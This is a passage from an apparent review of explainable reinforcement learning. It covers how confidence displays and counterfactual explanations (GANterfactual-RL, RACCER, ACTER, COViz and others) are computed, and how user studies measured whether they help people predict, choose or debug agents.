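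In a second 2022 paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, the same researchers report that self-assessments improved performance and helped operators see when to rely on the robot. Trust also increased. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) reviews several studies of these self-assessments, including one with a physical robot. It treats a small increase in trust in one study as a good sign, because a large increase might have meant that people trusted the robot merely for reporting something. None of these studies shows that a percentage would work as well as the five verbal labels.

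### Learning to discount a wrong figure

Users who can see how a robot's attempts turn out may learn to correct its percentages. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. Participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. They didn't know that each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one kind of confidence score for 50 trials.

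| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to discount an overconfident AI's stated confidence, and did almost as well with it as with the standard AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Participants found reversed confidence scores much harder to use. In that group, 44% never got reliably above chance, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

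Li and Steyvers model the learning with a straight line on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds the person believes = b + w × log-odds the AI states.

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to the person's error, much like the table robot's Q-values. People who failed to learn the reversed scores adjusted w far more slowly than those who succeeded.

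With the average starting values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, a stated confidence of 73.6% would seem like about 79%, while the prospect-theory formula gives 63%. The first model describes how people judge answers and the second describes how they weigh risks, so designers can't assume that one display adjustment would suit every use.

These results suggest that the table robot's users could learn to discount an introspection score that is regularly too high. Correcting the score would be harder if it ranked a risky action above a safe one, because a higher score would then mean a lower chance of success. Users would also need plenty of feedback, which they never get on the rejected action in a contrastive reply.

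### Relying on the right answers

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw an AI's confidence accepted its confident recommendations more often than its unconfident ones, as they should. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for them. In another experiment it reviews, explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones.

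A robot's user may be better able than these participants to act on a low chance of success. The user can take over the controls, as Conlon and colleagues' participants did, and may be able to steer around a crater that the robot would hit. If the user can't do the task any better than the robot, a warning only helps them decide whether to attempt it.

Confidence scores can also make people less careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of help. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and a confidence score. Showing them only search results and extracts of the evidence avoided this, and gave the best results when the researchers combined human and AI ratings. Without a verdict to accept, people had to reach their own conclusion from the extracts.

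In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. For the table robot, the closest equivalent would be an explanation that mentions something in the room, such as a locked door, instead of a percentage.

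## How counterfactual explanations of an agent are made

A program must discover that the lock matters before it can tell a user, "If the right-hand door had been locked, I would have gone left." Given the robot's state s, its action a and a different action a′, the program searches for the state s′ most similar to s in which the robot would choose a′. It minimizes the distance d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′, where π is the robot's policy. A person could do this for the table robot by locking one door at a time. But an agent that plays a video game receives pictures made of thousands of pixels, and most changes to a picture produce only noise.

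### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Researchers first developed such searches for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early method by Wachter and others that gives each altered application x′ the score

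λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and λ sets how much weight the difference between them gets. The application with the lowest score becomes the explanation, for instance "with a higher income, you would have got the loan."

Unlike a classifier, an agent doesn't come with labelled training examples that show what realistic inputs look like. Researchers can record the states it visits, but the recordings contain little about situations its policy avoids.

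An agent's states also follow from one another, so a state can resemble the current one and still be unreachable from it. Gajcin and Dusparic used a method designed for classifiers to find a chess position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. The position it found closely resembled the original, but no series of legal moves leads from one to the other.

The reason for an action may also lie outside the current state. An agent may turn right because of a key it picked up earlier or a reward it expects much later. A driverless taxi may take a detour to collect another passenger. The counterfactual "if my goal had been to drop you off first, I would have taken the shorter route" would reveal that reason, but one that changed only the road ahead would not.

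Three of the standards for judging these explanations come from work on classifiers. *Validity* means that the agent actually chooses the other action in the altered state. *Proximity* measures how similar the two states are, and *sparsity* measures how few features differ. A counterfactual should also be realistic. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that use counterfactual states, and it criticizes one picture from the game Ms. Pac-Man because the agent supposedly moves left although Ms. Pac-Man does not appear in it.

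### Drawing a different game picture

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presented the first counterfactual pictures for agents that play Atari games. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy were removed.

The simplest way to find such a picture is to search a record of the agent's play. The researchers let an agent play for 25 million steps and stored every picture with the action the agent took, so they could retrieve the closest stored picture in which the agent had chosen the other action. A picture retrieved this way is always genuine, but even 25 million stored pictures did not always include a close match.

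Their main method draws a new picture instead. The agent's neural network first turns a picture into 256 numbers, and its last layer turns those numbers into a probability for each action. The method alters the numbers until the desired action becomes more probable. Since many combinations of 256 numbers correspond to no real picture, Olson and colleagues trained another network to compress them into 128 numbers, among which typical states lie close together. The search then looks for the compressed version z that minimizes

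‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′)),

where z₀ is the compressed version of the original state and p(a′) is the probability of the desired action at z. The squared distance keeps the change small. The logarithm falls from −0.22 when the desired action has a probability of 20% to −2.3 when it has 90%, so a higher probability improves the score.

A generator network then draws the picture from the new action probabilities and a 16-number summary of the original picture. If the summary contained everything in the original, the generator could redraw it without using the probabilities. To prevent this, another network learns to predict the agent's action from the summary, and training removes from the summary whatever makes that prediction possible. The generator then needs the action probabilities to fill in the missing information.

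The generator can leave out small objects such as bullets during training. A bullet covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the training error, while slight errors across a large background add up. The researchers therefore made the training ignore very small errors, which kept the bullets in the generated images.

Olson and colleagues state that their method does not explain a policy's long-term effects. The method's search raises the probability of the desired action inside the agent's network, but the training does not test what the agent does when given the picture drawn from that search.

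### Treating each action as a kind of picture

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, borrowed a technique for turning photographs of horses into zebras without changing the background. They sort pictures of an agent's game into groups called domains, one for each action, so all the pictures in which Pacman goes left form one domain. To explain why Pacman went left, they use a generator G to translate the current picture s into the domain for another action a′, such as going right. The result is written G(s, a′).

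A second network, the discriminator, rates how real a picture looks (D_src) and estimates which action the agent would take in it (D_cls). The two networks train together on three loss terms. In the formulas, E is an average over many pictures.

The *adversarial loss* concerns realism:

L_adv = E[D_src(s)] − E[D_src(G(s, a′))] − gradient penalty.

The adversarial loss measures the gap between the discriminator's average ratings of real and generated pictures. Training the discriminator widens this gap, and training the generator narrows it, so the generated pictures come to look more like the game. The gradient penalty, λ_gp E[(‖∇D_src(ŝ)‖ − 1)²], stops the ratings from changing too abruptly between similar pictures ŝ.

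The *classification loss* concerns the action:

L_cls = E[−log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′))].

If the discriminator gives the desired action a probability of 50% in the new picture, the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11. The discriminator learns to estimate these probabilities from real pictures labelled with the actions the agent took.

The *reconstruction loss* discourages needless changes:

L_rec = E[‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁].

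The generator translates the picture into the new domain and back, and the reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the total difference between the result and the original. This loss discourages the generator from rearranging the whole maze, because the original would then be hard to restore. The generator's full loss is L_adv + λ_cls L_cls + λ_rec L_rec, where λ_cls and λ_rec set the weights of L_cls and L_rec.

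To collect varied training pictures, Huber and colleagues made the agent choose 20% of its moves at random, then discarded the pictures in which it had moved at random. They also removed duplicates and evened out the number of pictures per action. For one Pacman agent, skipping these steps lowered the validity of the explanations from 59% to 45%.

### How often the agent really changes its action

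The researchers trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and used two Space Invaders agents from the earlier study, one of which cannot see its own laser cannon. They measured validity by showing the agents the generated pictures and counting how often the agents chose the intended action.

| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded most for blue ghosts | 59% | 28% |
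| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its cannon | 53% | 17% |

The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so a random action would match the intended one 20% of the time in Pacman and 17% in Space Invaders. Four of the five results for the earlier method are about that low.

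GANterfactual-RL does much better, but between 30% and 54% of its pictures fail. One likely reason is that its generator learns from the discriminator's estimate of the agent's action, so a picture can change that estimate without changing what the agent does. The test may also cause some failures. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how things move, but the researchers gave them four copies of each generated frame, which show no movement.

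An invalid counterfactual picture can mislead the user. In one of Huber and colleagues' examples, Pacman doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and the counterfactual picture shows him taking it when a ghost is absent. The user can conclude that the agent was avoiding the ghost. That conclusion would be wrong if the agent would have taken the detour even without the ghost, perhaps because it never learned the shortest path. A system could avoid this by testing each picture on the agent and showing only those in which the agent takes the action shown, but some questions would then go unanswered.

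Invalid pictures may still show what an agent ignores. Olson and colleagues' method tends to leave irrelevant objects unchanged, so a cannon that never changes suggests that the agent can't see it.

Validity is more informative here than proximity, which was above 99% for both methods. Most of a game picture is background, so removing a ghost barely affects the average pixel, even if it completely changes the situation.

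Another method is to alter the picture first and then see what the agent does. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) does this by removing objects from game pictures. In the submarine game Seaquest, removing a shark changes the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. This method shows the agent's actual response, but it can only reveal the importance of objects that somebody thought to remove.

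### The lane the car could not reach

A counterfactual can be valid and realistic and still be useless as advice. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, give the example of a self-driving car that hits the vehicle in front. One counterfactual shows the car safe in the left lane, and another shows it safe in the right lane. But just before the crash, another vehicle was blocking the way left, so the car could only have moved right. A program has to examine the moves that led up to the crash to rule out the left lane, because the moment of the crash doesn't show that the way was blocked.

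RACCER and ACTER both search for a series of actions that leads to the alternative. RACCER searches possible futures from the present, so it produces what psychologists call *prefactual* statements ("if you increase your income, you will get the loan"). ACTER goes back a few steps and searches for different actions from there, so it produces counterfactual statements ("if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan").

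### RACCER's search over future actions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, judge a series of actions A by three scores, all of which should be low.

*Reachability* is the number of actions in A, scaled to between 0 and 1. *Fidelity* is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions, which the method calculates by turning the agent's Q-values into action probabilities and multiplying them. If an agent could fetch either a red or a blue key but nearly always fetches the blue one, a reader would learn little about how it behaves from an explanation that begins "if I had fetched the red key". *Stochastic certainty*, despite its name, is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the desired action after completing A. The method estimates that probability from ten simulated runs.

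The paper prints a second formula for stochastic certainty that leaves out the "1 minus", so a low score would mean an unreliable alternative. Lower is better in the reported results, which fits the first formula.

RACCER picks the series with the lowest weighted total. Suppose each weight is 1 and the maximum length is 20 actions. A two-step series that the agent would follow 30% of the time and that works in 80% of runs scores 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.0. A five-step series that works in 90% of runs, with the agent 90% likely to take each step, scores 0.25 + 0.41 + 0.1 = 0.76. RACCER would pick the longer series because the agent is more likely to follow it.

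The program finds good series by building a tree of possible futures, with the current state at its root and a branch for each action. It mostly explores promising branches but sometimes tries ones it has explored less. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not choose the desired action and presents the best remaining state.

The researchers tested RACCER in a five-by-five grid where an agent shoots a dragon, and in Frozen Lake, where moves on icy squares may fail. In the dragon game, trees can grow back and block the line of fire while the agent moves into position. They compared RACCER with a version of GANterfactual-RL.

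| | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability score | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic score | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Some of RACCER's advantage comes from the way the comparison works. RACCER filters out invalid alternatives, so its validity has to be 100%. Any GANterfactual-RL state missing from the tree of reachable futures automatically received the worst score of 1, including for stochastic certainty. These poor scores still show that GANterfactual-RL's states were almost never reachable.

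RACCER produced no counterfactual for 123 of the 500 dragon questions. In 80 of those cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken the action, so no valid counterfactual existed. GANterfactual-RL still produced a state for every question, and a user would have no way of telling that the agent would never take the action described.

### ACTER's search over past actions

ACTER starts with a failure, such as a crash, and the last k actions before it. It searches for another series of actions that would have avoided the failure from the same starting point, and evaluates each alternative on five criteria. The table shows these criteria for an example in which a car crashes after driving straight for five steps. In the alternative, the car moves to the right lane two steps before it would have crashed.

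| Criterion | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the alternative avoids this crash | Yes |
| Proximity | Average change per action | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Sparsity | Number of changed actions | 1 |
| Stochastic uncertainty | Chance of avoiding a crash when conditions vary | Estimated by simulation |
| Recency | How long before the crash the changes occur | 2 × 2/30 = 0.13 |

The recency criterion reflects a finding from psychology that people prefer to imagine changing recent events. Its score is the sum of the changed actions' distances from the crash, in steps, multiplied by 2/(k(k + 1)). When k = 5, a change one step before the crash scores 0.07 and a change five steps before it scores 0.33. The printed formula omits the distance, but the reported scores make sense only with it. Where actions are choices from a list, proximity is sparsity divided by k, so those two criteria always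 rank counterfactuals the same way.

"Stochastic uncertainty" is another misleading name, because it is the chance of avoiding failure and should be high. Validity is tested by replaying the original episode with everything else unchanged, whereas stochastic uncertainty allows the other cars to behave differently. An alternative can be valid by luck, for instance if the car slips through a gap that another driver would normally have closed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between what would have happened in a particular episode and what usually happens after an action.

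An evolutionary algorithm searches for alternatives. It starts with slightly altered copies of the original actions, combines and mutates them, and keeps the best. Every alternative must be valid, and the algorithm drops a valid one only if another does at least as well on all the other criteria. The user might therefore receive one suggestion that needs a single late change and another that needs two changes but is safer.

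In the highway test, a trained agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, and Gajcin and Dusparic searched the last five actions before each crash. ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, with an average of 2.36 suggestions for each. The other methods found one for 15% to 53% of the crashes, but they were a weak comparison because they could only try random replacements for a single action that seemed important. ACTER's suggestions avoided a crash in 85% of the simulated conditions, compared with 61% to 76% for the others.

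The results for a second task, growing a tomato plant in changing weather, are harder to interpret. Every method that found an alternative scored zero for stochastic uncertainty, which would mean that no suggestion saved the plant in different weather. Yet the researchers report that harvesting earlier often solved the problem, and an earlier harvest should work in most weather.

ACTER needs a simulator that can replay an episode exactly, which isn't available on real roads. A learned model of the environment might eventually replace the simulator. *Look Back* (2026) trained such a model on the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser. The model replays an episode with a different action but the same random events, such as the obstacles. It is meant for training agents, but an explanation method would need the same ability.

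### Smaller doses and guaranteed improvements

Some actions are amounts, such as a dose of insulin, and counting changed actions is too crude for them. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two series of doses as

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where aᵢ is an original dose, a′ᵢ its replacement and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero. An extra 0.01 units adds about 0.5 to the distance if the original dose was 0.02, but only 0.1 if it was 0.10.

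To find alternatives to an agent's actions, Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximize the total reward minus λ times the distance from the original actions. In their example, a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses earned a total reward of 12.8 over an hour, based on blood sugar. A different series of doses would have earned 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, while still following a doctor's rule to give 0.03 units whenever blood sugar was below 100 mg/dL. The new doses score about 13.1 at λ = 0.5, which is better than the original 12.8, but only about 12.6 at λ = 1, in which case the patient would receive no suggestion.

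*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) deals with uncertainty about how the environment works. Its method searches for the fewest action changes that keep the expected reward above a chosen threshold, even under the least favourable model consistent with what is known.

Methods like ACTER show how an outcome could have been better, but not why the agent acted as it did. For example, a user may learn that moving right would have prevented a crash without learning why the car stayed in its lane.

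### Where the two kinds of explanation overlap

RACCER and ACTER both calculate a chance of success for each alternative and use it to decide what to show. As in the memory-based method for the table robot, the chance is the share of runs that succeed, but here the runs are simulated and follow a fixed series of actions. An explanation could give this chance along with the change that was needed and the cases the figure covers, for example "If I had moved to the right lane two steps earlier, I would have avoided a crash in 85 out of 100 similar situations."

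"Success" means different things in the two methods. In ACTER it means avoiding the failure, while in RACCER it means that the agent would choose the action the user asked about, which might be a bad one. If the user asked about shooting, a 90% chance of success in RACCER means that the agent is 90% likely to shoot, however likely shooting is to win the game.

The estimates are also likely to be too high, because the search favours alternatives that happened to do well in simulation. Suppose 50 alternatives each have a true success rate of 70% and the program simulates each one ten times. The chance that at least one succeeds all ten times, and so appears certain to succeed, is about three in four. The program should estimate the percentage again from new simulations before showing it to the user.

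A counterfactual explanation can also require a minimum chance of success. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a method by Kobialka and others that finds the smallest change to an agent's whole strategy that would bring the agent to a desirable state with high probability.

### Comparing two futures

Another group of methods lets the agent keep acting and shows what happens. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) run an agent in its usual environment until a random moment. A second policy, designed to explore, then takes over for a fixed number of steps and leads the agent into an unusual situation. The agent's own policy resumes from there, and the user watches a video of the result. The agent can always reach the new situation because the second policy gets there through ordinary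 moves.

The videos show how an agent behaves in places it rarely visits, which could help a user judge whether it will cope in a new setting. They do not identify the smallest change that would alter a decision. Frost and colleagues could program the exploring policy by hand in their small grid world, but this would be difficult in a complex environment. The videos are also unlikely to help if the new setting follows different rules throughout.

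*Know your Trajectory* (2025) makes the agent deviate from one of its successful runs. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, every deviation from the selected run took longer, which suggests that the agent had chosen well. But the method selects runs in which the agent did especially well, so a user who saw only these could overestimate the agent.

The method of Alabdulkarim and colleagues, Experiential Explanations, adds reasons to the comparison. The agent's Q-values do not record whether it avoids a route because of stairs or because of distance. The researchers therefore train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward alongside the agent. For a source c, the predictor learns

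U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from that source alone, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula ignores the sign of the reward, so a penalty for falling down the stairs produces a large positive influence near the stairs.

In one example, a robot goes down around a wall although the user expected it to take the upper route, which looks shorter. The program simulates both routes and averages each predictor's values along them. The average for the stairs is higher on the upper route, so the robot answers that it fears falling down the stairs if it goes up and that going down feels safer. The user learns what the robot avoids and could, for example, block off the stairs. The explanation leaves out any predictor whose averages are similar on both routes.

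The word "fear" could mislead users about the risk. The formula takes the maximum over the next actions, so a fully trained predictor gives the value of heading straight for the stairs. That value partly measures distance, as the introspection score does. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it would be 0.81 whenever the robot could reach the stairs on its third move, even if the robot never falls.

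### Speed and plausibility in a bike-sharing system

Most of these tests used games or small grids. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. It bases its decisions on 38 pieces of information, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers. They also built two faster versions of RACCER that use ACTER's evolutionary algorithm, one searching the future (RACCER-Advance) and the other the past (RACCER-Rewind).

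| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 14 hours | Under 1 millisecond | 82% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% |

Plausibility is a weak requirement here. For example, a station must not hold more bikes than it has room for. Even so, 18% of GANterfactual-RL's states were implausible. The RACCER versions' states are always plausible because these versions consider only states that the simulation can produce.

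All four methods answered 99% of the questions, but the questions were easy because any state in which the agent would act differently counted as an answer, even if it would only move six bikes instead of five. A manager who asks why the agent sent bikes to one station instead of another would need a more specific answer. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users. They note that people who question a surprising decision need a quick reply, but even the fastest version of RACCER takes about half a minute.

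## Whether counterfactuals improve what people can do

Measures such as speed and plausibility can't show whether a counterfactual would help the manager of a bike-sharing scheme understand its agent. Gajcin and colleagues point to controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an agent and supported their decisions, but note that researchers have so far applied these methods only in simplified settings. Results in the user studies depend heavily on the task. Counterfactuals made participants better at naming an agent's priorities and spotting a fault, but not at choosing the right agent for a job or working out how to prevent a crash.

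### Predicting the next action

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's counterfactuals on people who had to predict an agent's moves in the dragon game. They recruited 153 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 63 saw RACCER's counterfactuals and 58 saw GANterfactual-RL's.

Participants first studied ten situations from the game. For each one, they saw the agent's action and two altered situations, one in which the agent would have chopped down an obstacle and one in which it would have shot at the dragon. They then predicted what the agent would do in ten new situations, without explanations. They did this for two agents, so each person made 20 predictions.

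The RACCER group got 76.19% of the predictions right and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94%, a difference of about one prediction in 20. A one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the direction the researchers expected, gave a p-value of 0.0185. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.037, which is also below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Nobody made the predictions without explanations, so this result could mean either that RACCER's counterfactuals taught people something about the agents or that GANterfactual-RL's misled them. The second reading is plausible because GANterfactual-RL was designed for pictures and often failed to change the agent's action in this game. Both groups had also seen ten real decisions by each agent, which may account for most of their correct predictions.

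Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested Experiential Explanations, which compare the agent's route with the one the user expected, and included a group that received no explanations. The 81 participants saw a map on which an agent had to reach a green square, and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. Some of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, but participants didn't know which.

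The researchers rigged the first prediction so that every participant got it wrong. Once a participant had chosen a route, the program decided which shapes were dangerous so that the agent would take the other one. Participants then had to work out why they were wrong, and three of the four groups received an explanation. The experiential explanation was, for example, that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer. Participants then made two more predictions on new maps with the same dangerous shapes. The numbers of people in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

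| Explanation | Both predictions right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Map coloured by the agent's values | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| None | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The group without an explanation got both predictions right more often than the 25% expected from guessing, so even these people had learned something from watching the agent. The experiential group did significantly better than this group, but its lead over the groups given the other two kinds of explanation was not significant.

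Participants needed to know which shapes were dangerous to do well on the test, and the experiential explanation identified them. A note saying "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked just as well without comparing any routes. Participants' written reasons fit this interpretation. In the experiential group, 71% reasoned with the kinds of information their explanation contained (objects and rewards), compared with 28% in the Q-value group and 21% in the coloured-map group. The researchers also generated explanations for a larger game with 15 influence predictors, but checked them only by computer.

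### Naming what the agent cares about

Huber and colleagues asked people to work out the strategies of three Pacman agents trained with different rewards. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and the action it took in each. Two of the three groups also had a slider that gradually turned each picture into a counterfactual, made either by GANterfactual-RL or by Olson and colleagues' older method. Participants then chose the objects they thought mattered most to the agent, up to two from a list of six that included ghosts, blue ghosts and power pills.

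Participants scored a point for each agent if they picked the object its rewards were based on and no wrong one. Picking Pacman did not affect the score, because every agent needs his position. The highest score was 3, and random picking would score between 0.2 and 0.5 on average, depending on whether people picked one object or two.

| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
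| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored about twice as high as the group without counterfactuals (one-tailed p = 0.001). This is some of the best evidence that counterfactual pictures help people understand an agent's strategy. Still, people with the best explanations misjudged almost half of the agents.

The unequal group sizes call for some caution. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded those who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly or never looked at a counterfactual. The last rule could not apply to the group without counterfactuals, which lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people. If careless participants were more likely to ignore the counterfactuals, the rule removed weak performers only from the two groups that had them.

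Excluding seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If they had scored 0.8, the average for people without counterfactuals, the group's average would have been 1.45. If all seven had scored zero, it would still have been about 1.27. The GANterfactual-RL group also differed from the others in having the smallest share of women and the most positive attitude to AI.

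The result for the older method is harder to interpret. Huber and colleagues expected its pictures to mislead people, because agents shown the pictures so rarely took the stated action, so they ran a one-tailed test of whether people did better without them. People instead scored higher with the pictures, and the p-value was 0.953. This doesn't support the prediction, but it also doesn't establish that the pictures helped, as the paper's discussion concludes. A test for a difference in either direction would have given a p-value of roughly 0.09. The advantage of GANterfactual-RL over the older method would also not be significant under such a test, because its one-tailed p-value of 0.038 would double to about 0.076.

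Participants were no more satisfied with counterfactuals than without them. Those who saw none gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, against 3.20 for those who saw the older method's. Huber and colleagues report that GANterfactual-RL did not increase satisfaction either (one-tailed p = 0.996). A p-value so close to 1 suggests that satisfaction was lower with its pictures than without any. Some participants complained of visual flaws in the pictures.

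A different kind of counterfactual shows what would have happened if the agent had taken another action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested one such method, COViz, with agents that drive on a simulated highway. The agents earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but each agent valued these differently. COViz plays a video of the agent's car alongside a red rectangle, which shows where the car would have gone if the agent had taken its second-best action and then carried on as usual.

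The researchers compared COViz with a bar chart that splits the Q-value of the chosen action into the three kinds of reward. After watching four scenes for each agent, participants said which of two rewards the agent gave more weight. They could look at the explanations again while answering. Participants in the first study each saw only one kind of explanation, while those in the second saw all three.

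| What participants saw | Share right, first study (115 people) | Share right, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Bar chart | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and bar chart | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bar chart with the video worked significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Showing alternative outcomes can therefore help people who already have another explanation. But the combined version's chart also covered the second-best action, while the chart shown alone covered only the chosen one, so the extra bars may have helped as much as the video did.

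The scores are also low for a choice between two rewards. Guessing should get half of these questions right, so every group except the combined one appears to have done worse than guessing. The paper, however, describes both single explanations as better than random. The low scores may be because the scenes were misleading without more context. Amitai and colleagues ran another version with scenes sampled according to how often the agent encountered them. When those scenes were uninformative, only the combination did better than guessing.

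### Choosing an agent for a job

Understanding an agent should help people decide when to use it. Two of these studies tested this directly, and neither found a benefit.

In the RACCER study, one of the two agents took longer routes around walls to keep costs down, while the other chopped through them to save time. Participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time (67 of 126 answers) and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62% (68 of 116). Neither result was clearly better than chance. The same participants had correctly predicted about three quarters of the agents' individual actions, but they often could not tell which agent suited which goal.

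Huber and colleagues gave their participants a similar task. For each pair of Pacman agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf to score more points and which one should play to survive longer. While choosing, they could see their own earlier descriptions of the agents and the same situations and explanations. None of the three groups did significantly better than the others.

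The researchers' explanation is that people also needed to know how Pacman works. Players often assume that whoever survives longest will score most, but the agent that avoided ghosts survived for an average of 6,490 steps and scored only 944 points. The agent that hunted blue ghosts lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. A participant could recognize that the first agent avoided ghosts and still choose it to collect points. The counterfactual explanation would have had to include the expected score to correct that mistake.

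This doesn't account as well for the RACCER result, where the questions were simply about cost and speed. Participants there studied the two agents one after the other and had to remember how they differed. The clearest difference was what each agent did at a wall, so people who saw few informative examples with walls would have had little evidence for telling the agents apart.

### Spotting a flawed agent

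Olson and colleagues ran two studies of their counterfactual Space Invaders images. In the first, people played the game for five minutes and then rated how real images looked, from 1 for completely fake to 6 for completely real. Real game images averaged 4.97, the generated counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated images was not statistically significant, but it was nearly a full point, so the result doesn't prove that people couldn't tell them apart.

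The second study had 60 participants from a university and its surrounding community, none of them experts in machine learning. They had to identify which of two agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship but had learned to play about as well as the normal one. The researchers had tried and rejected other handicaps, partly because people could see the fault just by watching the agent play.

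Participants first watched each agent play a full episode, then said which one had a malfunction and what it couldn't see. Next, they examined 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Each explanation showed the original picture, an altered one and a third with the differences highlighted. Half of the participants saw pictures generated by the new method, and the other half saw the closest match from the store of real game images. Finally, everyone saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the two questions again.

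| Answer | Generated, before | Generated, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With the generated pictures, the share of people who found the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%. The share who named both the correct agent and the correct fault rose from zero to 60%, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. With the real images, only 17% named both correctly. The paper's counts show that identification fell with the real images, though not significantly, which contradicts one statement in the paper that both kinds of picture significantly improved it.

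Practice is unlikely to be the main reason people did better the second time. The group with real images spent the same time on the same steps, with highlights and a chart, and did not improve. Practice may still have helped, because the study had no group that answered again without explanations. The final difference of 27 against 14 out of 30 is large for a study of this kind.

The real images probably did worse because some differed from the original in so many places that participants couldn't tell which change mattered. In one, the faulty agent's ship had moved, which hid the fact that the agent couldn't see its own ship. A realistic counterfactual can therefore be less useful than an imperfect image with only a few changes.

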